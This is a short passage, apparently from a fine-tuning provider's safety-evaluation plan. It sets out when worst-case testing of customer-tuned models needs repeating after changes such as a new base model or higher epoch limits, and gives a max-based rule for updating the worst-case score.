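| New base model | Repeat in full | Rerun recent jobs on the new model |
| New training method | Search the new method | Add jobs as customers start to use it |
| Higher limit on epochs or learning rate | Search only the newly permitted settings | Oversample jobs that use them |
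| New tool for tuned models | Test the saved worst models again with the tool | Test recent models again with the tool |
| New kinds of customer | No change | Draw a new sample |
| Stronger open model | Compare again, without retraining the hosted model | No change |

A higher limit is cheaper to test than a new base model because the old results still apply. The new worst case is

W(new) = max(W(old), the highest score among the newly permitted jobs).

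If the provider raises its limit from 10 epochs to 20, the team has to search only the jobs with 11 to 20 epochs. If the provider lowers a limit, the team never needs a new worst-case search, because removing jobs can't raise the maximum. But it may need a new sample, because customers who relied on the old settings will change their jobs to fit the new limit.
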